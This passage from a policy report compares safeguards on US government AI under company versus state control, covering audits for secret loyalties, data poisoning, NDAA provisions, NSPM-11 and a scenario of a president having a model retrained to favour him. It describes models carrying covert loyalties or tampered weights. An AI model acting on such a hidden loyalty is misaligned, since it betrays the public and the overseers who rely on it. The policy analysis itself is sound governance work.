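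Another objection, possibly the most significant according to O'Keefe and colleagues, is that testing could stop the government from adopting AI quickly enough. They are optimistic about designing rules that avoid this but have not yet done so.

This safeguard is somewhat stronger under company control because the president doesn't command a company's engineers, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic weakens that advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two legal and technical supports that would work for any developer. Courts could void government decisions made by agents that don't follow the law, which could restore a benefit payment but couldn't undo a missile strike. Alternatively, Congress could require agencies to use chips that run only certified agents.

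### Independent audits for secret loyalties

Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internals and training data, and ideally its training code and the history of changes to that code. Someone who inserts a secret loyalty may leave traces there that the model's answers don't reveal. Forethought also wants developers to take a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several places. If the weights later don't match the fingerprint, someone has altered the model. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already present when it was taken, so Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of development.

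A company's chief executive can refuse to let auditors in unless a law or contract requires it. The government can require a supplier to admit them, and other developers may have the skill to help with the audit. In a state project, the auditors would need clearances that the executive branch can withdraw, and there might be no rival developers to help them.

American law doesn't yet clearly require such audits. Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and tampering. Any of these could be used to build a loyalty into a model. The Pentagon must apply the resulting practices to contractors, but it must also weigh the harm of slowing AI down. Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect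 alignment", which suggests the Pentagon will favor speed.

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the models it uses, including their compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it isn't used solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this could leave out some of the most powerful models. A state laboratory's best model could remain "in research" while a few dozen officials use it.

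### Congress and the courts

Congress has more direct power over a state project than over a company because it funds the project, but it can use that power only if it knows what the project is doing. The 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including safeguards against misuse, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed as of June 30, 2026, though the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. Section 6602 also requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the safety and fairness of its AI, according to Lawfare.

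Courts are a more useful safeguard when a company controls the AI, because a company can sue when the government punishes it, as Anthropic did. The head of a state laboratory usually can't go to court to resist a president's instructions about its model. Citizens can challenge what either kind of AI does to them, but they have to know about it and show that it harmed them.

### Whistleblowers and shared access

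Forethought calls whistleblower protection a failsafe for when other forms of transparency fail. It wants secure ways to report misconduct and protection from retaliation. It also suggests that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. On a classified network, the alert would have to go to someone who has a clearance and can't be dismissed by the president, such as a member of a congressional committee.

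Company control protects whistleblowers better than government control does, but mainly on unclassified work. An employee who leaves a company can often find work at a rival, while someone who leaves a secret state laboratory may lose the clearance that the next job requires and can be prosecuted for giving classified evidence to a newspaper. The same secrecy laws apply to company employees on classified projects.

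Sharing capable models would give outsiders the means to check what a government or company does with its own. Forethought would share different capabilities with different people:

- Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, which would not be shared widely.
- People who secure critical systems would get powerful cyber tools first.
- Employees and auditors would share the AI used for AI research, so that nobody could use it alone to hide a loyalty.
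- Strategic advice would be available as widely as possible, and at least to all political parties, auditors and foreign governments.

Companies already have a commercial reason to share their models, while a state project can classify its best one. Sharing a model among agencies does little to restrain a president, because he directs them all, so Congress, the courts and outside auditors need access too.

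| Safeguard | Who operates it | Who could remove it alone | Works better under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | The agencies that buy or use the AI | The president or an agency head, unless a statute requires it | Company control |
| Limits on one person's force | The military | The president, unless a statute sets the limit | Neither |
| Refusal of illegal orders | The developer, with state testing | The head of the laboratory or company, through retraining | Company control, slightly |
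| Audits for secret loyalties | Independent auditors | Whoever controls access to the model, unless the law guarantees it | Company control |
| Congress | Legislators and their staff | Nobody, but secrecy can weaken it | State control, if Congress is informed |
| Courts | Judges | Nobody, but officials can disobey or delay | Company control |
| Whistleblower protection | Inspectors, committees and courts | Nobody can repeal it alone, but employers can retaliate | Company control, for unclassified work |
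| Shared access | The developer | The head of the project or company, unless the law requires sharing | Company control |

### Which rules bind the government's own AI?

Some current rules apply to any AI that the government uses, while others apply only to suppliers.

| Rule | Status | Binds a model the government built? | Binds a supplier's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on human judgment over force | Department policy, open to waiver | Yes, if it is in a weapon | Yes, if it is in a weapon |
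| Section 1061, on notice of waivers | Statute | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1533, on assessing major AI systems | Statute | Yes, above the user threshold | Yes, above the user threshold |
| Section 1513, on AI security | Statute | Its contract rules don't | Yes |
| NSPM-11, on censorship, bias and unlawful surveillance | Presidential directive | Yes | Yes |
| NSPM-11, on disabling or changing deployed models | Presidential directive | No | Yes |
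| Any-lawful-use terms | Defense secretary's order | No | Yes |

CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* says NSPM-11 bans using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because it only restates the law, as some contract terms do.

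The memorandum is tougher on suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that it bars them from disabling, degrading or modifying a deployed system without approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that it also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to administration policy. These rules protect operations from interference by suppliers, but they also make it harder for suppliers to object to abuse.

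In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda for civilian agencies. M-25-21 calls for testing and human oversight of "high-impact" AI, whoever built it, but lets an agency's chief AI officer waive these requirements. M-25-22 applies only to AI that agencies buy.

A pending U.S. Senate bill would cover any AI "designed, tested, developed, procured, deployed, or used by" the Defense Department. If other defense AI laws used this definition, they wouldn't exempt a model just because the government built it instead of buying it from a company.

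### One model across the executive branch

Suppose a president orders every agency to use the same AI model and wants it to put his directives first.

If a state laboratory built the model, the president can order the laboratory's director to retrain it, and can replace a director who refuses. The engineers can object, resign or go to Congress, but no outside company can withhold the model. The directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover most agencies' use of the model, which would be office work. The White House budget office's rules would require testing and human oversight for the most consequential uses, but the president can have the office rewrite them. There would be an independent audit only if Congress had required one or the president allowed it.

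Agency officials would be the next obstacle, since they control the accounts and permissions the model needs. The president could replace officials who resisted, as in the Social Security case. If the model ran on the laboratory's computers, the Privacy Act could also limit which records agencies sent there. Lawsuits might take months or years. Congress could refuse to fund the deployment, but a new law to stop it would probably need enough votes to override the president's veto.

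If the president bought the model, he would need a company willing to supply it on his terms. The company's leaders could refuse to train the model to put him first, and he couldn't dismiss them. But he could turn to a rival, and NSPM-11 gives national security agencies a reason to drop a company that repeatedly resists. Under ordinary procurement rules, a losing bidder could protest the contract. A protest usually pauses the award for up to 100 days, although an agency can override the pause for urgent reasons.

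Those months could give journalists, legislators and employees time to find out what the president had asked for. Rival developers could also look for hidden bias if the government let them test its version of the model. Bostrom's dual veto would therefore work mainly before installation.

Once the company's model ran on government computers, most of the remaining safeguards would be the same as for the state's model. Privacy law might even be a smaller obstacle if each agency ran its own copy.

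Congress could prepare for both cases by requiring a human official to approve binding decisions and giving an auditor outside the executive branch access to every version of the model. The president could still disobey such a law but couldn't repeal it alone, and officials who refused to help him could cite it in their defense.
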